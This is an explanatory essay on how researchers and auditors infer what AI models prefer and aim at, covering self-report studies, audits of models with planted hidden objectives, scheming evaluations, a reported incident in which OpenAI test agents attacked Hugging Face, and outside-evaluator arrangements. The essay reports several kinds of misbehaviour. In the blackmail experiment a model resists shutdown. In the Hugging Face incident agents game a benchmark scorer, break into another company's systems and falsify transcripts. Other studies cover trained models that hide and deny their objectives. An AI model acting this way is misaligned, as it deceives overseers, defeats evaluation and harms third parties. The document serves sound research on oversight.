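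The models also nearly always preferred questions designed to elicit what they write when free to write anything. Wang and colleagues call this a preference for leisure. These were the only questions in the set of 200 that language models had written. Models generally preferred well-written questions, so style may explain part of the result.

A preference can guide what a model chooses without affecting how well it does a task. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. They used each model's choices to rank the outcomes within each subject, and these rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition.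 The prompt included a promise that the sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

When the model was promised an outcome it had ranked high, its entries beat those it wrote for a low-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The judges were a panel of language models that did not see the promised outcomes. They could recognise better work, since entries won 76.8% of the time when Zhou and Ackerman added an instruction to try hard.

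The models may not have believed in the sponsor, or their rankings may just be a consistent way of answering that kind of question. The models did respond to some stated consequences, since entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written for no stated cause. But Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so this result is weak evidence about each model's own ranking. They also cite work by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on their performance. So a principal who offers an agent a menu of rewards can't assume that an outcome the agent says it prefers will motivate it.

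### The costs behind a decision

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models to describe the preferences behind their medical decisions, which neither of the studies above did. They gave models patient descriptions covering possible heart disease, possible diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. Each model estimated the probability of illness and separately decided whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The researchers then calculated which penalties for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral would best explain the model's decisions.

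Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. If the probability of illness is p, the expected penalty is 1 − p for diagnosing it, 4p for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring. A model with these penalties should rule out illness when p is below 0.125, diagnose it when p is above 0.5 and defer in between. If it still defers when p is 0.9, it is acting as if the penalty for deferring were less than a tenth of the penalty for a false alarm.

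The calculation requires the model's probability as well as its decision. Leaving deferral aside, a model that diagnoses illness at a stated probability of 0.3 must treat a missed illness as at least 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If its actual probability were 0.7, any ratio above 0.43 would explain the same diagnosis. Yamin and colleagues therefore checked how far errors in the stated probabilities could affect their estimates. Random errors of about 10% changed the median ratios by at most 2.5%.

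They also asked each model which costs it would use, both in general and for particular patients. The table shows how often each set of costs led to the decision the model had made.

| Model | Costs it stated in general | Costs it stated for the case | Costs fitted to its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
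| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

Picking one of the three actions at random would match about a third of the decisions, so two models' statements were of little or no use. All the models tended to exaggerate how much worse they treated a missed illness than a false alarm. The fitted costs had an advantage because the researchers chose them to match the same decisions they were then compared with. They were also easy to fit where models deferred almost every time, because a deferral cost near zero explains that behaviour. For Llama, stated costs did almost as well as fitted ones, mainly because the fitted costs explained its decisions poorly.

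The fitted costs depended on the prompt. When Yamin and colleagues added a probability to the prompt, even one the model itself had estimated earlier, models deferred less and the implied cost of deferral rose.

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety and two other attributes, and name the attribute that mattered most. A formula fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4% of new ones. The attribute the model named matched the one that counted most in the formula 61.0% of the time.

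Some of that mismatch probably comes from errors in the formula. When it predicts the wrong choice, the attribute it picks out favours the option the model rejected, so the model would rarely name that attribute. If the model's answer never matched the formula's in those cases, the two would match in 76% of the rest (0.610 ÷ 0.804). By that estimate, a model still misidentifies its main reason about a quarter of the time, even with only four possible reasons.

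### How the question changes the gap

The size of the gap between a model's stated preferences and its choices depends on whether it may decline to choose. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared 24 models' rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with the values the models' choices favoured in 3,000 written dilemmas. They call these choices revealed preferences, but by Wang and colleagues' standard the choices are also statements, because they had no consequences.

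The rank correlation between Llama 3.1 405B's stated values and its choices in the dilemmas was about 0.2 when it had to pick one value from every pair. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the questions about values and the researchers dropped those answers.

Suppose a model has a firm preference in 40% of comparisons and picks at random in the rest. If it must always choose, its statements and choices agree in 70% of comparisons (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5). If it can say when it has no preference, they agree in every remaining comparison, so the measured gap disappears even though the model has not changed.

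When models could decline to choose in the dilemmas, many declined most of the time, and the correlation between their statements and choices fell to around zero or below. Too few choices remained to produce a reliable ranking. A high correlation may therefore hold only for comparisons on which a model has firm views, while the principal's decision may depend on a comparison on which it has none.

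Telling models to follow their stated values did not reliably make their choices match those values. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of values into its instructions before presenting the dilemmas. A few models then made choices that matched their stated values better, but many, including every Claude model, made choices that matched them less well.

### Descriptions that would fit any model

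A model could describe its behaviour fairly accurately without knowing anything about itself, if it knew how AI assistants usually behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested for this with twelve model configurations and nine sets of behavioural tests. For each of many academic subjects, one set measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. The model predicted its rate for each subject, and Blandfort and Pawar correlated these predictions with the actual rates. They then asked the model the same questions about "capable AI agents in general".

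| What the model saw | Correlation when asked about itself | Correlation when asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Seeing the questions helped predict a model's behaviour, but asking about that model in particular did not. Other models' self-reports predicted its behaviour better than its own did, with a correlation of 0.35, and the other models' average measured behaviour predicted it better still, with a correlation of 0.53.

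Self-knowledge can't be detected where every model behaves alike, and on some tests the models differed little. They differed most in tests of discrimination and in two sets of tests on following company policy, but there the correlations for self-reports made from a description were −0.11, 0.01 and 0.08. Larger models did not do detectably better. The one small sign of specific knowledge was that predictions made after seeing the test questions added slightly to what other models' behaviour already revealed.

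A principal can learn no more about a particular assistant from a generic self-description than from babbling, though nobody has to be strategic to produce such a description. It may still help her set a prior for assistants as a group.

Self-reports also understated rates of misbehaviour by 0.19 on average. A principal could add that amount back, just as she would subtract a known bias from an exaggerated report. This would correct the average, but she still would not know in which situations the model is more likely to misbehave.

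### Evidence that models can report accurately

The best evidence for self-knowledge comes from preferences that researchers planted. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned two models to make choices using randomly generated weights that the training data never stated. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), the weights the models reported correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their choices. The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense, since the weights were random and models without the training reported weights that showed almost no correlation. Each question also came in a fresh conversation, so the models could not have inferred the weights from their earlier choices.

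*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result from another group. Models trained to make risky decisions called themselves "risk-seeking" when asked.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) followed this ability through training. Qwen3-32B was trained to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, each with random weights for five attributes of some product. After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report. A principal who saw only the choices would notice little difference between the two versions, but could rely only on the later version's account of itself.

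Smaller models in the same family learned to choose about as well but did not learn to report. Those with 4 and 8 billion parameters gave reports that correlated negatively with their choices, which Atkinson and colleagues can't explain. Their other experiments suggest that it matters where in the model a preference is stored. A model processes text through a series of layers, and during training the planted preferences moved to earlier ones. When the researchers let a 14-billion-parameter model store new preferences only in the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its reports became much more accurate. They suspect that the parts of a model that put information into words can use a preference only if it appears in an early enough layer.

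Atkinson and colleagues' results suggested a way to assess a model's self-reports without reading them. They measured how much the same parts of a model contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity score averaged 0.34 for 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 for 32 that did not, with standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.10. If the scores followed normal distributions, 56% of accurate reporters and 1.4% of inaccurate ones would score above 0.3. A score above 0.3 would then be strong evidence of accuracy, with a likelihood ratio of about 40, while a lower score would be weak evidence against it, with a ratio of 0.45.

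Other evidence on introspection is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues, in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. However, Siyuan Song and colleagues found that models' judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than those of other models. Jack Lindsey added the internal pattern for a concept, such as writing in capitals, to a model while it answered a simple question, and in some trials the model could say what was unusual.

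These successes are compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's results. A planted preference governs one narrow kind of choice, and the model reports it as a few numbers in much the same setting. In Atkinson and colleagues' study, the preference also belongs to a fictional character rather than to the model. A tendency to give in under pressure, by contrast, shows only over many conversations. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models got better at the narrow kind of prediction they had practised, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described what they used to do.

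*Can LLMs Introspect?* raises a related doubt about the planted weights. When asked about its preferences, the model may be recalling a fact stored during training rather than observing how it decides. A principal could rely on that fact until further training changed the model's choices but not its description of them.

### What choices alone cannot show

Even though models often describe themselves poorly, a principal cannot infer their preferences entirely from what they do without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their paper is about machines that learn what people want, but the argument applies to any agent that may make mistakes.

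They divide an agent into a reward, which says how good each action is for the agent, and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour. Suppose an agent can either ask permission before spending money or spend it straight away, and it always asks.

| Reward for asking | Reward for spending | Planner | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks the action with the higher reward | Asks |
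| −1 | 0 | Picks the action with the lower reward | Asks |
| 0 | 0 | Always asks, whatever the reward | Asks |

The agent in the first row wants to ask and does so, while the agent in the second row wants to spend but always chooses wrongly. Watching the agent in more situations does not help distinguish the two, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves every choice unchanged. Asking the agent what it wants does not help either, since its answer is another piece of behaviour that the same reversal can explain.

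Scientists normally dismiss accounts as absurd as the second row by preferring simpler explanations, but that preference does not rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the reward and planner. Reversing both adds almost nothing to the program, so the second account is about as simple as the first. The third is among the simplest. They argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account would probably be longer than any of these, because it would have to say which of an agent's many habits are mistakes and how large each mistake is.

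All three accounts predict the same choices, so a principal can forecast this agent's behaviour without choosing between them. She does need to choose if she plans to act on the agent's wishes or correct its errors. If a developer built a more competent successor with the same reward, it would always ask under the first account and never ask under the second.

To choose between the accounts, she has to assume something about how the agent plans. Economists traditionally assume that people choose what they want. That assumption excludes the second and third rows, but it also implies that every mistake is something the agent wanted to do. If an agent sent a confidential file to the wrong address, she would have to conclude that it wanted to.

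A weaker assumption is that the agent usually picks the better option and its errors are random. If it asks permission 90% of the time, the standard formula gives asking a reward that is ln 9, or about 2.2 units, higher than spending. Yamin and colleagues' method makes this assumption. If they had reversed every cost and assumed that models tend to choose the action with the highest cost, their formula would have fitted equally well.

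Random error is a poor description of many real mistakes. Suppose that 90% of the time the agent simply picks whichever option comes first, and "ask" always comes first. The formula would give the same 2.2 units of preference for asking. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by randomising the order and estimating the effect of position separately. They assumed that a model does not prefer an option for being first, which is surely reasonable but came from their judgement rather than the data.

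Armstrong and Mindermann call such judgements normative assumptions. People constantly make them when deciding that somebody has acted against her own interests, and they often agree. But the judgements vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions, so an inferred preference partly reflects the person who inferred it. Planted preferences avoid this difficulty because the researchers know what they trained the model to prefer. A principal can use them to check her methods, though she still has to assume that preferences nobody planted work in the same way.

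### Telling lies from ignorance and instability

When a model's statement does not match its choices, the model may be lying, may not know its preference, or may not have a stable one. The table shows the expected results of three tests in each case, assuming that a model reports any preference it knows and has no reason to hide.

| Test | If the model is lying | If it does not know | If the preference is unstable |
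|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the choices with different wording and order | Choices stay the same | Choices stay the same | Choices change |
| Let it answer without exposing itself | Reports become less favourable | Reports stay the same | Reports stay the same |
| Show it a record of its choices | Reports may stay false | Reports improve | Reports improve only for the recorded conditions |

Some of the preferences that language models express change when the options are reordered or the prompt is reworded. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with questions, 6 of the 20 models had position biases so strong that, given two questions they liked equally, they would choose the one in the favoured position at least 76% of the time. Yamin and colleagues found that stating a probability changed the costs implied by a model's decisions. Blandfort and Pawar, however, found that models gave consistent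 predictions when asked repeatedly, so random answers do not explain why their self-reports failed.

Blandfort and Pawar questioned models with a list experiment, which protects a respondent much as Warner's die does. Usually, people in one group read a list of harmless statements and each report only how many apply to them. A second group gets the same list with an embarrassing statement added. If the average count is 2.1 in the first group and 2.4 in the second, about 30% of the second group have admitted to the embarrassing statement, but nobody can tell which ones. Wherever the models' direct self-reports had failed, the list experiment was large enough to detect hidden admissions but found none, so the failures point more to ignorance than to lying.

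It does not rule out lying, because a model could recognise the purpose of the list and keep its count low, or training could have made denial automatic in any format. Some results suggest that models hold something back. In PropensityBench, a set of tests for dangerous behaviour, models nearly always denied that they would misbehave, but when they had to say which of two situations would make them misbehave more, their answers correlated at 0.21 with their behaviour. Their answers about AI agents in general predicted that behaviour equally well, so what the models withheld was probably general knowledge about AI systems. Blandfort and Pawar accept that their tests can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

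Showing models their own records raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.19, as one would expect if they had not known how they behave. But a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, predicted their behavior better from the same records, with a correlation of 0.28. A principal who has such a record would do better to give it to an outside analyst than to ask the agent to interpret it.

None of these tests has a known error rate, because nobody knows the true cause of an ordinary model's false report. Researchers have planted causes, but in separate studies. The models in *Spilling the Beans* had hidden objectives and lied about them, while Atkinson and colleagues' early version of Qwen had learned preferences that it could not report. Neither study mixed both kinds of model with others whose preferences change with the wording, then asked investigators to sort them blind. That experiment would show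 how often each test misclassifies ignorance as lying, at least for planted causes. Without those error rates, a principal who catches a model making a false statement about itself can't calculate how much to lower her estimate of the probability that it is aligned.

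## Outside assessments of what AI systems are aiming at

Auditors who investigate an AI system's aims rarely find out whether their conclusions were right. Researchers can measure auditors' accuracy by planting an aim in a model, as in the studies of self-reports, and asking the auditors to find it.

### Audits with a known answer

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues had four teams investigate a model without telling them its objective. The model had learned to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, including exploiting their known flaws. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because it had learned that reward models favoured recipes with chocolate. The three teams that could study the model's parameters and training data discovered the objective, while the fourth, which could only send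 the model messages, did not. This suggests that access to parameters and training data helps, but four teams and one objective are too few to show how much.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested an automated auditor on many more cases. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or keeping a secret geopolitical loyalty, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Half of the 56 resulting models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents describing it. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, using a more effective method for half of them than for the rest.

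The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and an audit succeeded if any guess was right. The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of audits using conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool had another model write many passages of text, which the audited model then continued outside its usual chat format.

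With this tool, the auditor succeeded in about 85% of audits of models that had learned from documents. The overall average implies a success rate of only about 31% for models that had learned from conversations. We can apply these rates to the principal in the delegation example, who has a prior of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.75, by assuming that the auditor reports every hidden aim it finds and never accuses an aligned model.

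| Audit | Hidden behaviours found | Posterior after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation alone, all models | 35.5% | 0.70 |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 0.78 |
| Best tool, models trained on documents | 84.6% | 0.91 |
| Best tool, models trained on conversations | 31.4% | 0.69 |

A clean report would therefore be enough for her to delegate only in the second and third cases. She would not know which case applied to an ordinary model, because an aim that arose by accident in training might be easier or harder to find than a planted one.

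The table also assumes no false alarms, which AuditBench cannot measure because every model in it has something to find. If the auditor with the best tool wrongly accused more than 16% of aligned models, a clean report would leave the principal below her threshold. An auditor that makes ten guesses about every model will make some wrong ones, and false leads can be convincing, as when the control model confessed to a sinister aim it had never learned.

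An auditor's findings also depend on where it looks. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their auditor the results of Petri, a tool that puts models through prepared scenarios, many of them about sabotage. With these results, the auditor identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17 with conversation alone. But it identified the planted behaviour concerning animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. A principal who hears that an audit found nothing therefore needs to ask which behaviours it was designed to detect.

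Tools for examining a model's internal activity were less useful than in Marks and colleagues' exercise. For models that were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but they did little for models trained on conversations. None of the tools let the auditor search the training data, as the successful teams in that exercise could. Some tools produced useful clues, but the auditor used them too little, could not separate the clues from noise, or failed to turn them into a correct guess. A more capable auditor, or a human one, might do better with the same tools.

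### Tests of ordinary models

When nobody has planted an aim in a model, assessors usually put it in an invented situation and see what it does. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said such results are hard to apply outside the situations tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said the results become less accurate as assessors move from single models to systems of several agents.

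According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that many tests for scheming rely on anecdotes and lack hypotheses or control conditions. The institute compared them to studies in the 1970s that mistook anecdotes about chimpanzees for evidence that the animals could use sign language.

Transformer's example is an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers let models read a fictional user's emails. The emails showed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair, and Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and kept closing off the model's other options. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, defended this as a way of showing people what the risks look like.

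The experiment shows what a model can do under pressure. But every model in it tried to prevent the shutdown in some way. If aligned and misaligned models both do that, the result has a likelihood ratio of 1. To learn about a model's aims, a principal needs a comparison, such as the same emails without the threat of a shutdown, or a situation in which only a misaligned model would misbehave.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

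In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to analyse the incident. Their findings appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026).

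The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, where they could question staff. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board, and to about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning. They estimate that these transcripts contain a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the main week of the incident.

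Each ExploitGym task asked an agent to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The agents soon found a way to work out the proof without doing the task, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting it the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the proof.

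Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed to carry out the attack mainly to understand the scorer so they could fool it. They consider stealing solutions a less likely main aim. Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so they had little reason to look for one.

The evidence for this ranking is only suggestive. An AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and listed every motive it detected. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 agents, an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89, and a wish to help other agents in 21. When it had to choose one primary motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. If 15 of the agents it assigned to the scorer were actually more interested in solutions or records, the two motives would be about equally common.

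Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these classifications carefully, and they say that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. For example, an agent might want another agent's records to see how the scorer had treated them. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the transcripts, and about 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. An automated auditor may be lenient towards a model related to it. Agents had also inserted false entries into at least 96 transcripts, although all the ones the researchers found were small and obvious tests.

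An agent's written reasoning is still a statement, but these agents had less reason to distort it than an answer to an investigator. They worked hard to disguise their actions from the scorer but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning. Several also deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information about the scorer for others. This may be weaker evidence that they wanted to help other agents than it appears, because many of the volunteers believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway and so may have had little to lose.

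OpenAI initially gave a different motive. In July, it said the agents had tried to cheat by getting ExploitGym's solutions directly from Hugging Face, according to SC Magazine UK's *Hugging Face 'attacker' revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*. In its August summary, OpenAI said the agents' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which fits either motive.

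In both accounts, the agents were trying to cheat, but the accounts imply different remedies. If the agents mainly wanted solutions, putting the solutions out of their reach would remove their reason to attack. If they wanted to fool the scorer, they would have kept looking for information about it even if they already had every solution.

Neither account settles what the agents ultimately wanted. They may have cared about passing the test, about helping one another, or about neither. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they followed requests on the message board. The transcripts would look similar whether an agent valued helping others or had merely learned to follow their requests.

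To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need to examine the agents' training or put them in new situations. OpenAI's terms excluded questions about how the behaviour arose, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something more harmful. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had since deactivated, so Wijk and colleagues could not query it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for a fuller inquiry, which would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and could take weeks or months.

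### What assessors can see

METR's investigation covered one incident, but other arrangements apply to developers' models more generally. The oldest is testing before release, in which an outside group examines a model and the developer reports some of the results in a system card published with the model. An assessor who sees only a finished model has the same disadvantage as the team that failed in Marks and colleagues' exercise. Readers of a system card also depend on the developer to report what the assessor found.

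In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further by admitting embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic says its evaluators will be able to observe training, talk to staff and examine how it builds and deploys models. This access would let them investigate where a model's aims came from, which METR could not do at OpenAI.

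In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that six people can't audit a company of that size. He argues that they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents and would have to leave some areas unexamined. His objection matters most when the assessors find nothing, because missing some problems doesn't make the ones they do find less real.

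OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups will have access to some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI had promised.

Apollo's assignment comes closest to testing what a model is aiming at. A team of six will spend four months examining four claims about "subversion", meaning models covertly working against their developers' intentions. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not produce it, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Evidence about internal use is especially valuable because models can recognise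 tests. If the last claim is false, Apollo can rely less on the other three, because it could miss subversion that had occurred.

The remaining two arrangements focus more on the developer's procedures. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It provides for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. The outside auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Those controls include monitoring a model's alignment, so the auditor might learn something about the model's aims, but only indirectly.

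An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large developers of the most advanced AI models to have an independent audit every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, these include unredacted versions of documents that the public sees only in part.

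The auditor will use this access to answer a narrower question than what the model is aiming at. DLA Piper (2026) describes the audit as a test of compliance with the part of the law on safety frameworks, which are developers' published plans for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A developer could follow its framework exactly and still release a model whose aims nobody had identified. But the audit can show whether the developer ran the tests it promised, which the principal needs to know before relying on their results.

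### Who chooses, pays and edits

In all these arrangements, the developer chooses its assessor. The accord does not create a common auditor appointed by the government, and under SB 315 the developer hires its own. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the auditor cannot have any financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, and that the fee cannot depend on the result. This bars the developer from paying for a favourable report, but the developer can still choose a more lenient auditor the following year, as polluting plants in Gujarat could.

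Anthropic will directly pay its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which is owned by the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture might therefore lose more than the evaluation fee if a harsh report damaged its relationship with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money.

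An assessor that refuses payment can still depend on the developer it assesses. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It also relies on developers to give it access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge worrying that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they say this affected some of their judgements in drafting and editing, although they stand by their conclusions. A principal should therefore expect such a report to be somewhat gentler in tone than its authors' private view, even if every statement in it is true.

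Developers also have some control over what assessors publish. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited the researchers to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report had more than 100. The researchers stated at the start of the published version that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they had noted.

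Such a statement helps because a reader can draw an inference from a gap only if she knows it is there. Suppose an assessor's main finding is favourable for every aligned system and unfavourable for every misaligned one, and that in 20% of cases it would reveal a trade secret. If the developer removes the finding only in those cases, a gap is equally likely for both kinds of system, and the principal's probability that the system is aligned stays at 0.6. If the developer also removes every unfavourable finding, a gap is five times as likely for a misaligned system, and that probability falls to 0.23.

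The two reasons for removing a finding can be hard to separate. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* quotes a person familiar with past dealings as saying that what companies consider trade secrets can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. In September, Anthropic's chief executive said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control," but two people told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish.

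Both companies dispute or qualify that account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has already worked with control their conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it does not seek approval over the full text, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Its November terms with Apollo let it ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

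Apollo has less freedom to publish what OpenAI's employees tell it. It can do so only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

Outside assessors also need employees who are willing to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes the employees' account and says the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Whichever side is right, employees who believe the dismissed researchers may tell assessors less.

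SB 315 makes at least part of each audit public. Carahsoft, a technology supplier that has summarised the law, says a summary and a redacted version of the auditor's report must be published within 30 days. Under the accord, the outside auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's own board. This may help the company correct a problem, but it does not by itself inform anyone else.

### Checking the assessors

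Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, asked who audits the AI auditors in a November opinion piece on the accord (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Schellman sells AI assessments, so Desai has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair. The accord sets no single testing method and leaves the companies to develop standards together. SB 315 requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in AI safety. These rules may exclude incompetent auditors, but they are a weaker check than surprise repeat readings like those in Gujarat.

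Two reports on the same incident may rely on the same evidence, so they don't necessarily check each other. OpenAI and METR published separate accounts of the Hugging Face attack on the same day, but OpenAI had supplied METR's data and drew partly on METR's investigation for its own report. METR did not see OpenAI's report beforehand or try to confirm its claims. Advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, also helped OpenAI validate its findings. If the records OpenAI collected had left out something important, METR might have missed it too. METR's researchers tested for this by tracing a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts, and used the results to estimate how much of the activity they had seen.

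The closest equivalent to a repeat reading would be for a second group to assess the same model with its own access and without seeing the first group's conclusions. But if the two groups disagree about the model's aims, nobody can measure those aims to find out who is right, as an engineer can measure particles from a chimney.

Models with planted aims offer a way around this difficulty. A regulator could occasionally give an assessor one of these models, along with some that have no planted aim, and record how often the assessor finds the aim and how often it raises a false alarm. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their 56 models, but an assessor could look up the answers, so a fair test would need new ones. The assessor should also not know which assignments are tests, or it might take more care with them than with its ordinary work. This would be difficult to hide from embedded evaluators,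 who know which company they are working in and can talk to the people who trained the model.
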